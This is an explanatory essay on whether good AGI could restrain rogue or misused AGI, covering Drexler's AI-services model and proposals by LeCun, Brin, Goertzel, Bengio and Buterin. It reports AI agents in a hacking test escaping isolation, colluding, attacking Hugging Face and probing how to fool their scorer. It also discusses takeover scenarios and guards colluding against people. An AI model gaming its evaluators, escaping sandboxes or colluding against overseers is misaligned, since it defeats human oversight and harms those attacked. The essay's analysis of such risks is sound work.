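# The hope that good AGI will keep bad AGI in check: the arguments of Eric Drexler and others, and their weaknesses

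## What the hope claims and what it assumes

People who hope that good AGI will keep bad AGI in check accept that somebody will sooner or later build a dangerous AI system, and they expect other advanced AI, working for people, to restrain it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has developed the idea in most detail. The explainer *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* mentions the AI researcher Yann LeCun among others who have suggested some form of it. By 2026 a version was common in the industry. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) reported that executives and researchers wanted AI to help set limits on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), investigate the ones that go rogue and stop them.

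### A system at large

Suppose an AI system with goals its makers never intended has copied itself onto rented and stolen servers in several countries, and nobody can switch it off. Thousands of equally capable AI systems work for governments, hospitals, banks and software companies. What would those systems do about the rogue one?

Much of it would be ordinary security work done very fast. They could search network records for the intruder, fix the software flaws it exploits, cancel stolen passwords and trace the money that pays for its servers. Some could guard the laboratories and factories through which it might reach the physical world. Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) considers two harsher tools, both narrow programs rather than AGI. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power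 the rogue system needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would follow the rogue system onto infected machines and delete it there. The hunter might have a large advantage, because a government can give it whole data centres, while the rogue system has to gather computing power from scattered devices and fight their defences. Vermeer calls these tools highly speculative.

Without such help, people look poorly placed to stop a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which analysts and current and former US officials played a committee of the National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. Many players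 thought an effective response might by then be nearly impossible. They did not know which systems they could shut down. They had also had to guess at first who was attacking, which mattered because stopping a rogue AI required quick cooperation with China to lock down networks, while a Chinese attack required nearly the opposite. The scenario kept technology and known vulnerabilities close to those of 2025, so the players' pessimism applies to a world without a large force of defending AGI.

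### Good AGI, bad AGI and misalignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually taken to mean AI that can do nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Smith and colleagues point out that some definitions depend instead on whether a system could rapidly reach superhuman ability. Writers also disagree on whether AGI has to be a single agent or could be a large collection of specialised systems, and much of Drexler's case depends on the answer.

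Good AGI is one or more advanced AI systems that reliably serve the people responsible for them, and that those people use to protect others. Bad AGI is advanced AI that pursues harmful ends, either because it has harmful goals of its own (misalignment) or because it obeys someone who wants to do harm (misuse). A system that helps its owner seize a country is therefore bad AGI, however obedient it is.

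Misaligned and misused systems pose quite different problems for a defender. The owner of a misaligned system will usually want it stopped and may hand over passwords, records and the power switch, but threatening the owner won't change what the system does. A misused system is directed by a person whom police can arrest or an army can threaten, but who will do everything possible to keep the attack going. Much of the technical literature covers only one of the two. Vermeer, for example, uses "rogue AI" to mean a system outside human control, which excludes an AGI that obeys a terrorist. The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* covers misuse. It describes a world in which AGIs follow orders, and vicious people order theirs to attack first while better people are still hoping for peace.

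An AI system can become misaligned without any malice. Developers train it by rewarding results that they can measure, and it may learn to pursue a high score at the expense of what the score was meant to measure. In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), an account by one of the outside investigators, describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents already had a trick for working out the answer to any task in the test, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had reached their answers. Most of the attackers were trying to learn more about the scorer and how to fool it.

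### Four senses of keeping in check

Defenders might prevent a bad AGI from coming into existence, deter it from attacking, block its attacks, or contain the damage from those that get through. Writers on the subject easily shift from one to another, but success in one does not imply success in the next.

In the opening case, prevention has already failed, but the thousands of defending systems could still stop the next dangerous system by looking for secret training projects or policing the supply of chips. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would run only with a valid authorisation. Such measures might prevent every later rogue system but do little about one that already has working hardware.

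Deterrence works on an attacker that has something to lose and can receive a threat. In the exercises, the rogue AI did not communicate, and the players asked for some account of its motives before they could decide how to approach it. A threat to shut down any single agent might also have carried little weight with the July agents, since several volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs early because the results would help the others. Deterrence also leaves the attacker in place, and from outside, years of successful deterrence would look much like quiet preparation. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, compares hostile AI systems to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids isolated and hopeless attacks until it has a real chance of winning.

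In the July attack, Hugging Face failed to block the attacker but contained the attack fairly well. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of its machines, and the attacker then collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal clusters of computers over a weekend. The company's own AI helped to raise the alarm, and its analysis agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Staff closed the hole, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and found no tampering with the public models, although the company was still checking whether the attacker had reached customers' data. Containment did not disable the attacker. When Hugging Face published its account, it did not know which model had driven the attack and had no means of switching that model off.

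The defenders could protect every power station and bank they guard while the rogue system kept copying itself elsewhere. They could also hunt down every copy, but only a week after one of them had released a pathogen. Containment is most useful against harm that people can repair, such as a breach of a computer network, and least useful against harm that spreads by itself or kills at once.

### The argument in five premises

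Proponents seldom set the hope out as an argument, but it can take that form. Dangerous AGI will exist sooner or later. Good AGI will nonetheless keep it from causing a catastrophe or seizing power, provided that:

1. People can build powerful AI that serves them without that AI itself becoming the threat.
2. The systems that do the checking will not side with the systems they check.
3. The defenders' resources and defences are sufficient.
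4. People let the defending systems act fast enough and widely enough.
5. The defending systems are ready in time.

*Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* gives only two conditions: developers must learn to align the defensive AI reliably, and that AI must keep a strong strategic advantage over any unaligned rival. The longer list is useful because each of its five conditions can fail while the other four hold.

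The thousands of defending systems could be strong, in place early and free to act, but still be misaligned. If they could overpower any AI on Earth, they could presumably overpower people too, and the world would face thousands of rogue systems instead of one.

Collusion is a separate danger, since a system might do its everyday work faithfully and still be a bad guard against other AI. By Cotra's account, the agents in the July attack were often eager to help one another without being instructed to, even when it brought no benefit to their own task. They were not guards, so the incident is only indirect evidence about how guards would behave, but it does show that we cannot assume AI systems will be rivals. Karnofsky argues more generally that the balance of power many people expect among AI systems with different owners does not help if the systems share goals that differ from human ones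 and are willing to coordinate.

Good AGIs can also lose even if they stay loyal. Outnumbering a bad AGI by thousands to one may be enough in a contest for computing power or money. It is much less reassuring if the attacker needs only one success while the defenders have to cover every target, or if, as the explainer suggests, infecting people is intrinsically easier than curing them.

The hope also assumes that defenders will be permitted to act, and a lack of permission has already caused trouble. When Hugging Face wanted to analyze the records of an attack on it, it first gave them to leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and refused the requests, while no usage policy held back the attacker. The company had to run GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers instead. Hugging Face survived the delay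 and had a substitute available. If a defending AGI needs a government's consent to enter a foreign network, or a court's to touch a private server, the delay might not be survivable and there might be no substitute.

Finally, the hope assumes that defences will be ready before an attack. Even trustworthy, well-supplied and fully authorised defences are no use to people who die before engineers finish building them, and an attacker who expects such defences has a reason to strike early.

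If the five premises were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The numbers are only an illustration, and independence is a poor assumption because evidence for one premise can count for or against another. A dependable method of alignment would make the defending systems safer, probably make them less inclined to collude, and give people better grounds for trusting them with wide powers. But the measures that make a guard safe may also make it weak. In *The second system problem*, the blogger Dynomight imagines a guardian AI that loses to an unrestricted AI because its builders' alignment measures made it slower, less well informed or more limited in its actions. Vermeer similarly worries that a hunter/killer AI may not be able both to beat a rogue system and to stay under human control, unless its greater computing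 power makes up for its restraints.

### What depends on the answer

The worst outcome in this debate is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world against all opposition. In the usual story, an AI gains one through intelligence far beyond the human level, which it uses to invent weapons, break into computers and manipulate people. Karnofsky argues that human-level AIs might gain one through numbers alone. On estimates of the computing power needed to train and run the first human-level system, its developer could use the computers that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a workforce equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. This is alarming if the copies are hostile, but if they serve people, the defenders would have this workforce, because the developer starts out with the computers.

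A decisive strategic advantage leaves no second chance once somebody has it, so a world that relies on prevention alone has to succeed every time. If fifty projects were able to build a dangerous AGI, and each had a 2 per cent chance per year of letting one loose, the chance that at least one would do so within a year would be about 64 per cent. If every project were ten times as careful, the chance would still reach roughly the same figure over ten years. Prevention would also have to cover rival states' projects. O'Malley (2026), in *Only a good guy with an AI can stop a bad guy*, observes that even if one country could control its own AI, others are building it too, and that Chinese models have consistently been only months behind American ones.

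If the hope is sound, people can survive the existence of a dangerous AI system somewhere in the world. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that defences able to stop a superintelligence as it tries to take over would work whether it was misaligned or controlled by a criminal, a rogue state or a company bent on taking power. With such defences, even AI that anyone can download would no longer threaten human existence. Solving alignment alone could not achieve this, because nothing would oblige a malicious builder to use the solution. A commenter under *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* thinks it "much more robust" to make sure that someone builds the good AGI than to try to stop everyone from building a bad one.

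If the hope is mistaken, one failure anywhere may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and safety again depends on prevention. Vermeer reaches that conclusion after finding no dependable remedy for a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. Some people expect an outcome in between. A reader replying to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* thinks that AI defences can work against AGI but not against systems that invent and plan at a truly superhuman level, so they would provide only temporary protection, lasting months to years.

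## Who holds the hope, and in what forms

People who share the hope disagree about who should run the good AGI. Some would give it to everybody. Others would have AI systems compete as independent parties and report one another's offences, while a third group would put a guardian in charge of the world's safety. Still others would start with defences such as secure software and filtered air, which work no matter who has the strongest AI.

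### Many hands

Elon Musk and Sam Altman gave the best-known early version of this hope when they announced OpenAI in December 2015. They planned to give the organisation's work away, and the journalist Steven Levy asked whether that would empower "Dr. Evil". Altman, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), answered that most humans are good and collectively contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried more about a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

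Under this plan, the good AGI belongs to ordinary users. Musk wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human will", which addresses misuse better than misalignment, because decent owners offer little protection if their AIs all picked up the same flaw in training. Altman's comparison also leaves out the police, courts and locks that decent people rely on to restrain everyone else.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, compared good AIs to police and armies. In January 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told TIME that society should open AI up as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". After that, he said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI". He said smarter, good AIs would take down an AI that behaved badly, whether it was poorly designed or had been programmed that way by somebody who wanted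 to dominate others.

The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, and that nobody would have one in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that plenty of Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have the legal monopoly. A state can survive many privately owned weapons, but a rifle is weak next to a state's arsenal, and its owner can't make a million copies of it. The comparison only helps LeCun's case if private AI would be just as weak next to the AI of the police.

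LeCun gave fuller reasons two months later in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. He expects AI to improve gradually, passing through systems about as clever as a cat or a parrot, while developers correct its guardrails as they go, much as engineers took decades to make jet engines reliable. He thinks many groups will build AI, some of them will make it controllable, and people can use the controllable systems against any that go rogue. He also expects everyone to have an AI assistant that screens their messages, so an AI built to manipulate people would first have to get past another AI at least as smart as itself. And he thinks nobody will get far ahead, because knowledge spreads quickly. His example is AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, which others reproduced within three months.

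These reasons are in tension. If competitors can reproduce a breakthrough in three months, so can a malicious group with enough hardware, and the good side's AI will not be much smarter than the bad side's. LeCun's case then rests on the good side having more computers, people and money. Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is a more careful version of the same thought. It says that a good AGI with the same resources as a bad AGI could use any strategy the bad one could.

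LeCun once went further in a Facebook post that he labelled as not really serious, which Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun wrote that if somebody built a malevolent AGI, people could build a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. He argued that with equal computing power the narrow AI would win, because it could put everything into the fight while the AGI also had to spend resources on taking over the world. Vermeer's hunter/killer AI is a similar idea, proposed seriously. LeCun pointed to narrow programs that already beat people at chess, but chess restricts both players to a fixed set of legal moves. An AGI could hide, pay someone to protect it or cut the other program's power supply, and a program that could handle all of that would need abilities too broad to count as narrow. Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,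 corrected the post's premise. The people LeCun was teasing worried about a capable system that harms people as a side effect of pursuing a badly specified goal, not about a malevolent one.

LeCun held the same view in 2026. In a speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week, he called the dangers of open AI "very widely overstated" and likened limits on access to limits on the printing press (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He also promoted Project Tapestry, in which countries and institutions would train a shared model together. Each would keep its own data and send the others only the numbers the model learned from it. In October he told journalists in Seoul that AI advances gradually in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity (reported by Park, 2026, for the Korean outlet iNews24).

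The attack on Hugging Face did not change his mind either. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done exactly what OpenAI asked of them. He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He added that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, that weakens his own hope, because the laboratories most likely to produce his AI police, those with the most computing power and talent, can't secure their own tests. The agents also exchanged messages against OpenAI's intentions, which makes it hard to believe that they were only following instructions.

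LeCun's gradualism also has a weakness. Breaking into computers is largely a coding problem, so an AI could become an extremely dangerous hacker long before it understood the physical world as well as a cat does. In 2024 LeCun said that language models could barely reason or plan. By 2026 he conceded that they could invent new things "a little bit" in coding and mathematics, though he insisted that human-level intelligence was more than two or three years away.

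The founders' argument has returned in the dispute over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* quotes the supporters' slogan, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", and reports their claim that good people can use open models to defend themselves. The July attack is a fair example in their favour, since the attacking agents came from a company that keeps its best models closed and the defenders had to fall back on an open one.

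### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

The classic reply to Musk and Altman is the same Slate Star Codex essay, which the blogger Scott Alexander published within days of their announcement. It opens with an alternative history in which some far-sighted people in 1920 worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anybody can build from parts of a Model T engine, but a small mistake in assembly destroys the hemisphere. They post the instructions to every household in the world, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

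Alexander thought the founders were worrying about malicious developers when careless ones were the greater danger. If Dr. Evil ever used a superintelligent AI, he wrote, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy", because it would mean that somebody could control one. He imagined a race between two other developers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win any fair race by skipping years of tests. Alexander had hoped that the race would be unfair because the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. If Dr. Good publishes everything, that advantage disappears and the most careless developer sets the pace of AI progress, because Dr. Amoral can download the unfinished work and switch it on.

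The argument depends on two conditions, and Alexander defends both. One is a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability almost at once. His example is an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands more to reach people with nuclear weapons. He concludes that nearly all the differences in intelligence that matter in practice lie in a narrow band, which AI could cross quickly. Computers also do not share the biological limits on human brains, such as the width of the birth canal. He suggests that once researchers had the basic principles, they might get from cow-level to human-level intelligence and beyond just by simulating more neurons.

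The other condition is that AI is hard to control. Alexander gives the example of Google Maps, which after years of work by excellent engineers still occasionally gave directions that led off a cliff. Google could patch it, but an AI more powerful than its makers might refuse the patch, much as people would refuse to eat their own children if aliens who had created humanity said they had intended this. Tests on a system about as intelligent as a cow would also reveal little about a superhuman one, which would have many more ways to cause trouble.

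He then asks what disaster openness is supposed to prevent. If AI develops slowly, a government can regulate or break up a company that becomes too powerful, so nobody needs to give the technology away. A company could overpower the government only if its AI became more powerful than the army before anybody noticed. That would be a fast takeoff, in which openness would give Dr. Evil the same power. This is a strong reply to fears about companies, but a weaker one to the fear that the government itself will use AI to seize or keep power, since nobody stands above the government to break it up.

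At least one of OpenAI's founders largely agreed. Willison (2024) quotes an email in which Ilya Sutskever, the company's first research director, accepted that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as AI came closer, and that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He still thought sharing everything was right in the short term, partly because it helped with recruitment. Altman's fears have also changed, and by October 2026, according to Park, he was among the executives warning that people might be unable to control AI.

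Others defended openness. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, wanted the public to overwhelmingly oppose secret, large-scale AI projects. His answer relied partly on the amount of computing resources that the first human-level AI would need. If only a few organisations have such resources, a download alone would not be enough for Dr. Amoral, and the public can watch those few organisations. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, found AI safety researchers divided over openness, because many also feared concentrating the power to build AGI and choose its values.

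Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan would make the most sense if AI moved slowly from below human level to above it. He thought the world would then probably end up with many AIs of similar ability, which people could adjust until they cooperated. Several laboratories have since advanced close together, as in that scenario, but the July attack shows that developers still can't reliably control what they build. Alexander spends little time on a world of slow progress and poor control. In that world, Dr. Amoral's AI would face many others of similar strength, as Altman wanted, but some of those might be misaligned too.

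### Rivals that inform on one another

Musk wanted each AI to be an extension of its owner, but David Brin, a science-fiction writer, wants powerful AIs to be separate individuals. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, a 2023 essay for Wired, he proposed that people deal with powerful AIs only if each one is identifiable and has a core of its identity stored in a known piece of hardware. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) says he thinks almost everyone pictures advanced AI as a corporate slave, a blob that spreads without limit, or a single ruler like Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, and that all three would end in disaster. In his view, an AI that is an individual can have rivals and can be held accountable for what it does.

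Brin would start by rewarding the most powerful AIs for becoming individuals, because AIs controlled by a corporation or a politburo cannot be rivals. He would then reward them with memory, processor time or other resources for exposing each other's faults. An AI that grew larger and smarter while behaving well would earn the right to reproduce, perhaps by splitting into smaller AIs, so that no competitor became too big for a fair contest. He takes the method from markets, democracy, science, courts and sport, where rivals have an interest in catching cheats. "Reciprocal accountability" was already his theme in an April 2023 interview (Thies 2023, *If When podcast interview with David Brin transcript*). In January 2026 he still held this view, calling such competition the only method that ever tamed human predators (Brin 2026).

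This approach is attractive because it doesn't require any AI to be good. A selfish AI can serve as a guard if it gains more by reporting another AI than by joining it. The approach therefore requires much less success at alignment than Altman's or LeCun's, but it does require the AIs to stay rivals. Alexander's hard takeoff would end that rivalry at once, leaving one AI that nobody else was capable of reporting on.

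Human courts and markets also work among people of roughly equal ability. When one AI accuses another of hiding a flaw in a million lines of code, a human judge may have to ask a third AI who is right. One of Brin's readers said competition among AIs would need laws, rules and umpires, and Brin agreed. Another asked who would set the standards. Brin accepts that some AI will try to cheat and become Skynet, or do something his "dumb ape brain" can't imagine, and says there comes a point when you must trust your children. But the hope is supposed to cover the case where that trust is misplaced. His rewards also depend on people controlling the memory and processors, and an AI that had stolen its own would have no reason to care about the rewards.

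Christine Peterson, Mark S. Miller and Allison Duettmann also want many parties to hold each other in check, but they begin with the computers on which the AIs run. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, which they wrote for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies advanced technology, describes civilisation as a superintelligence that already exists. It consists of people and machines, knows far more than any individual and has no single goal. Voluntary dealings, such as trade, tend to move it in directions that people want. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann would rather strengthen that tendency than replace it with a single AI with designed values, because no design would clearly serve people better and the world is unlikely to adopt one.

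This works only if the parties cannot break into each other's computers. Even if the builders of the first AGI contain it perfectly, the three expect knowledge of how to build AGI to spread and other people to release their own. Only the mechanisms that other systems use to enforce agreed rules would then limit a released AGI. It could switch those mechanisms off if it found a flaw in the computers they run on, so a world safe against AGI would also have to be safe against cyberattack.

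Peterson and colleagues say that researchers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, in which a program can use only the files and functions it has been explicitly given, so an intruder who takes over one program gets very little else. Getting these techniques adopted is hard because the world has built software and hardware worth trillions of dollars on weaker foundations. Peterson and colleagues hope to grow secure systems inside the old ones until the new systems can replace them, as personal computers did with mainframes. They do not expect a disaster to speed this up, because after a major breach organisations tend to spend even more on the familiar methods that failed, since an emergency seems a bad time to try anything unusual.

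Their most detailed plan for guards concerns weapons made with advanced nanotechnology, though AGI would raise similar problems. Surveillance by a central authority invites abuse. Letting everyone watch everyone else, as Brin proposed in his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, would curb abuse but destroy privacy. They prefer a network of automatic monitors that reveal nothing to people until someone crosses a line agreed in advance. The monitors would also watch each other and take immediate physical action against any that malfunctioned. To earn trust, engineers would design the network in public, and countries would switch it on at the same moment. The idea descends from the "active shield" that Drexler proposed in 1986, as does his later picture of a prepared world. Together the monitors would hold an effective monopoly of force, so they would have much of the power of a central ruler.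 The plan therefore depends on the monitors not colluding against people.

### A guardian

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", has explored the plan that Peterson and colleagues most want to avoid. In essays of 2011 and 2012 he asked whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny", a single AI somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to worldwide surveillance systems and controlling a large force of robots. Its job would be to stop anyone from building something catastrophic, such as a hostile AGI, a nanotechnological weapon or an engineered disease, until people understood how to create much greater intelligence safely.

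Goertzel tried to keep the Nanny from becoming a permanent ruler. Its builders would give it strong inhibitions against rewriting its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing things that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew beforehand. It would have to listen when thoughtful people said it had misread its instructions. Within 200 years it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI.

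Nobody has to approve the Nanny's actions one at a time, and it has no rivals to collude with, but nearly everything depends on alignment. If the builders get its goals slightly wrong, the misaligned system already controls the cameras and the robots. Even a perfectly obedient Nanny would tempt every government to seize control of it. These risks probably explain why Goertzel presented the idea only as an option to consider. Similarly, the race in Alexander's essay ends well only if Dr. Good finishes first and the resulting AI protects human values. Alexander spends much of the essay on how hard it is to be sure that Dr. Good has succeeded.

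In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Journal of Democracy, 2023), Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, proposed a network of public-interest laboratories in several democracies. They would be independent of commercial pressure, study how to make AI safe, and prepare defences against rogue AI, whether it had escaped control or was obeying somebody. Having several laboratories would avoid a single point of failure, and governments would oversee them jointly so that none could use the defences to gain power. Bengio put regulation first and wanted the defences ready because regulation might fail.

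The laboratories would need AI roughly as strong as whatever they were preparing to fight. Public bodies would then have to keep up with the richest companies in the world while taking more care than those companies do. This is Dr. Good's problem again, and public funding solves it only if the sums are very large or governments slow the companies down. Some of the defensive work would also have to stay secret, since attackers could learn from a published defence what to avoid, and secrecy makes it harder for the public to check the guardians.

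Bengio has since changed his mind about what sort of AI should keep other AIs in check. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that develops what he calls Scientist AI. It would explain and predict events but have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. People could put it between an AI agent and the outside world, where it would estimate the chance that a proposed action leads to serious harm and block the action if the chance was too high. An AI without goals has less reason to betray anyone, which helps with both alignment and collusion. But it can only block actions that pass through it, and the actions of a rogue AI on stolen servers would not. For that case Bengio still needs the defences he described in 2023.

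Bengio's disagreement with LeCun about open models has sharpened too. Fortune (2026) reports him warning that anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safety filters, and that releasing models able to find and exploit software flaws could give bad actors that ability directly. He also said that a lag of about six months between competing models did little to reduce the risk. LeCun thinks it is enough for the bad side to trail behind, but Bengio argues that a six-month-old model can do as much damage as it could when it was new, unless somebody has used those six months to repair what it attacks.

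### Defensive technology first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to use that time to strengthen the targets. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", short for defensive accelerationism, where the "d" can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. He argues that societies should speed up technologies that help people protect themselves and be more cautious with those that help people attack or dominate others. His examples of protective technologies include air filters, early detection of new diseases, software that engineers have proved free of certain flaws, tools for judging whether information is true, and local supplies of energy. Duettmann considers her own work closely related. In *Gaming the Future* (2024), an updated version of a book she wrote with Miller and Peterson, she recommends the book as an account of many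 themes of the d/acc movement.

Buterin wants households, companies, cities and states to run the defences, rather than a single guardian, with AI helping to design and operate them. An air filter works equally well against a terrorist's virus, a rogue AI's virus and ordinary influenza, so defenders can use it without first finding out who is attacking, a question that slowed the players in Smith and colleagues' exercises. An air filter is also hard to use for ruling people, unlike most AI systems built to fight other AI systems.

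In *d/acc: one year later*, published in January 2025, he still relied mainly on defence but no longer counted on it being ready before very powerful AI arrived. He favoured legal liability for people who build, deploy or use harmful AI and, if that proved too weak, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI computers would contain a chip that needed fresh signatures every week from several international bodies. The signatures would cover all such computers or none, so nobody could exempt particular machines.

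In July 2025 Buterin applied the argument to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which a misaligned AI takes over and, in one ending, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He doubted the timetable but accepted it for the sake of argument. He objected that in the scenario the AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences barely improve. He wrote that if the strongest AI can cover the planet in factories and solar panels by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, filters and germ-killing lamps in our buildings by then. People could also use AI on their own devices to resist an AI that tried to manipulate them. He concluded that helping one well-meaning company or country to win the race is less attractive than it looks, because the rest of the world need not be helpless.

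Buterin's reply shows that *AI 2027* makes the victims too passive, but it assumes that the second-strongest AI is on our side. In the scenario, the leading American and Chinese systems are both misaligned and strike a bargain at humanity's expense. Buterin also needs people to install air filters before they have seen an attack, and Peterson and colleagues found that societies are slow to replace weak foundations even afterwards. Alexander's race is less of a problem for Buterin than for Altman or LeCun, because publishing the design of an air filter doesn't help Dr. Amoral. The race still limits his time, since a hard takeoff could leave only weeks for work that takes years.

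Each version needs all five premises to some extent, but they put their weight in different places.

| Version | Who would run the good AGI | Premise it leans on most |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands (Musk, Altman, LeCun) | Ordinary users and well-resourced developers | 3: the good side's resources are sufficient |
| Rival AIs (Brin) | The AIs themselves, under human rules | 2: the AIs do not side with each other |
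| Secure, decentralised systems (Peterson and colleagues) | Many parties, none of them in charge | 5: secure computing is in place in time |
| AI Nanny (Goertzel) | One global AI with standing powers | 1: the guardian is aligned |
| Public-interest laboratories (Bengio) | Several democracies jointly | 5: the laboratories keep pace with the threat |
| d/acc (Buterin) | Households, companies, cities and states | 3: defences can beat a stronger attacker |

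## Drexler's model of superintelligence as a collection of services

Goertzel's Nanny and the machine Dr. Good hopes to finish are single systems that people would have to trust with nearly everything. Eric Drexler thinks people can have superintelligent help without building such a system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited job, and calls the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. He wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom was a colleague. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had led many safety researchers to imagine advanced AI as a unified agent that plans and acts across many domains to pursue open-ended goals.

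In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) sees a parallel between Drexler's AI services model and his work on nanotechnology, where Drexler promotes factories that place atoms precisely instead of tiny machines that copy themselves. In both fields, Drexler tries to get the useful products without building the thing that might run out of control.

### What counts as a service

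A service is a task that an AI system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. In Drexler's phrase, services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His favourite example is translation. A translator takes text in one language, returns it in another, and is then finished. It might need deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering to translate superbly, because people write about all of them, but this knowledge doesn't give it any further task once the translation is done.

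Bostrom had argued that agents with very different final goals would all try to stay in existence, keep their goals unchanged, become smarter, improve their technology and acquire resources, because these help with almost anything. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, remarking around 1990 that even the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could lead a machine to turn everything within reach into chess-playing hardware. Drexler accepts the argument for goals that concern an indefinite future, but a system that has to return a translation in two seconds gains nothing from owning another data centre next month. He also draws on Bostrom's own principle that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal, which implies that a highly intelligent system can have a small goal that is soon achieved.

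Drexler thinks that optimising an AI harder for a bounded task usually makes it less dangerous, whereas many safety researchers expect harder optimisation to make an AI more dangerous. An efficient translation system won't be able to plan a route, just as a racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, because unused abilities take up memory and computing time. He writes that the optimised parts of an AI development system will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

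Drexler says this argument holds only if the goal is limited in space, time and scope, and developers penalize the use of computing power and unwanted side effects. If they reward only the final result, the best way for the system to achieve it may involve using or damaging other people's property.

### Research that speeds itself up

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, causing an "intelligence explosion". Later writers usually imagined an AI that rewrites itself. Drexler thinks an explosion is possible without any such AI. He argues that if advances in AI can gradually automate every human task, they can gradually automate AI research, since it is made up of human tasks.

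AI development includes inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and laying out chips, and none of these jobs requires a system that can do everything. When Drexler was writing, programs could already search for better network designs and training rules, although people still had to define the range of possibilities. If one program finds a better training algorithm, engineers can use it to train a better chip-design program, and the new chips speed up the next search for algorithms. AI progress then speeds up further progress, even though none of the programs has changed since its release. The cycle gets faster as more of the engineers' work is automated.

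Drexler can separate progress from self-modification because he distinguishes learning from competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems. Software developers routinely separate learning from performance. Self-driving cars, for example, collect experience on the road, a central team uses it to train a new version, and the cars download that version after testing. A fleet of *N* cars gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one car would need. If engineers promptly correct each new kind of error, any particular car has at most about a 1/*N* chance of being the one to suffer it. Separating learning from performance also helps safety, because a system that does not change after release is still the system its developers tested.

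### General intelligence without a general agent

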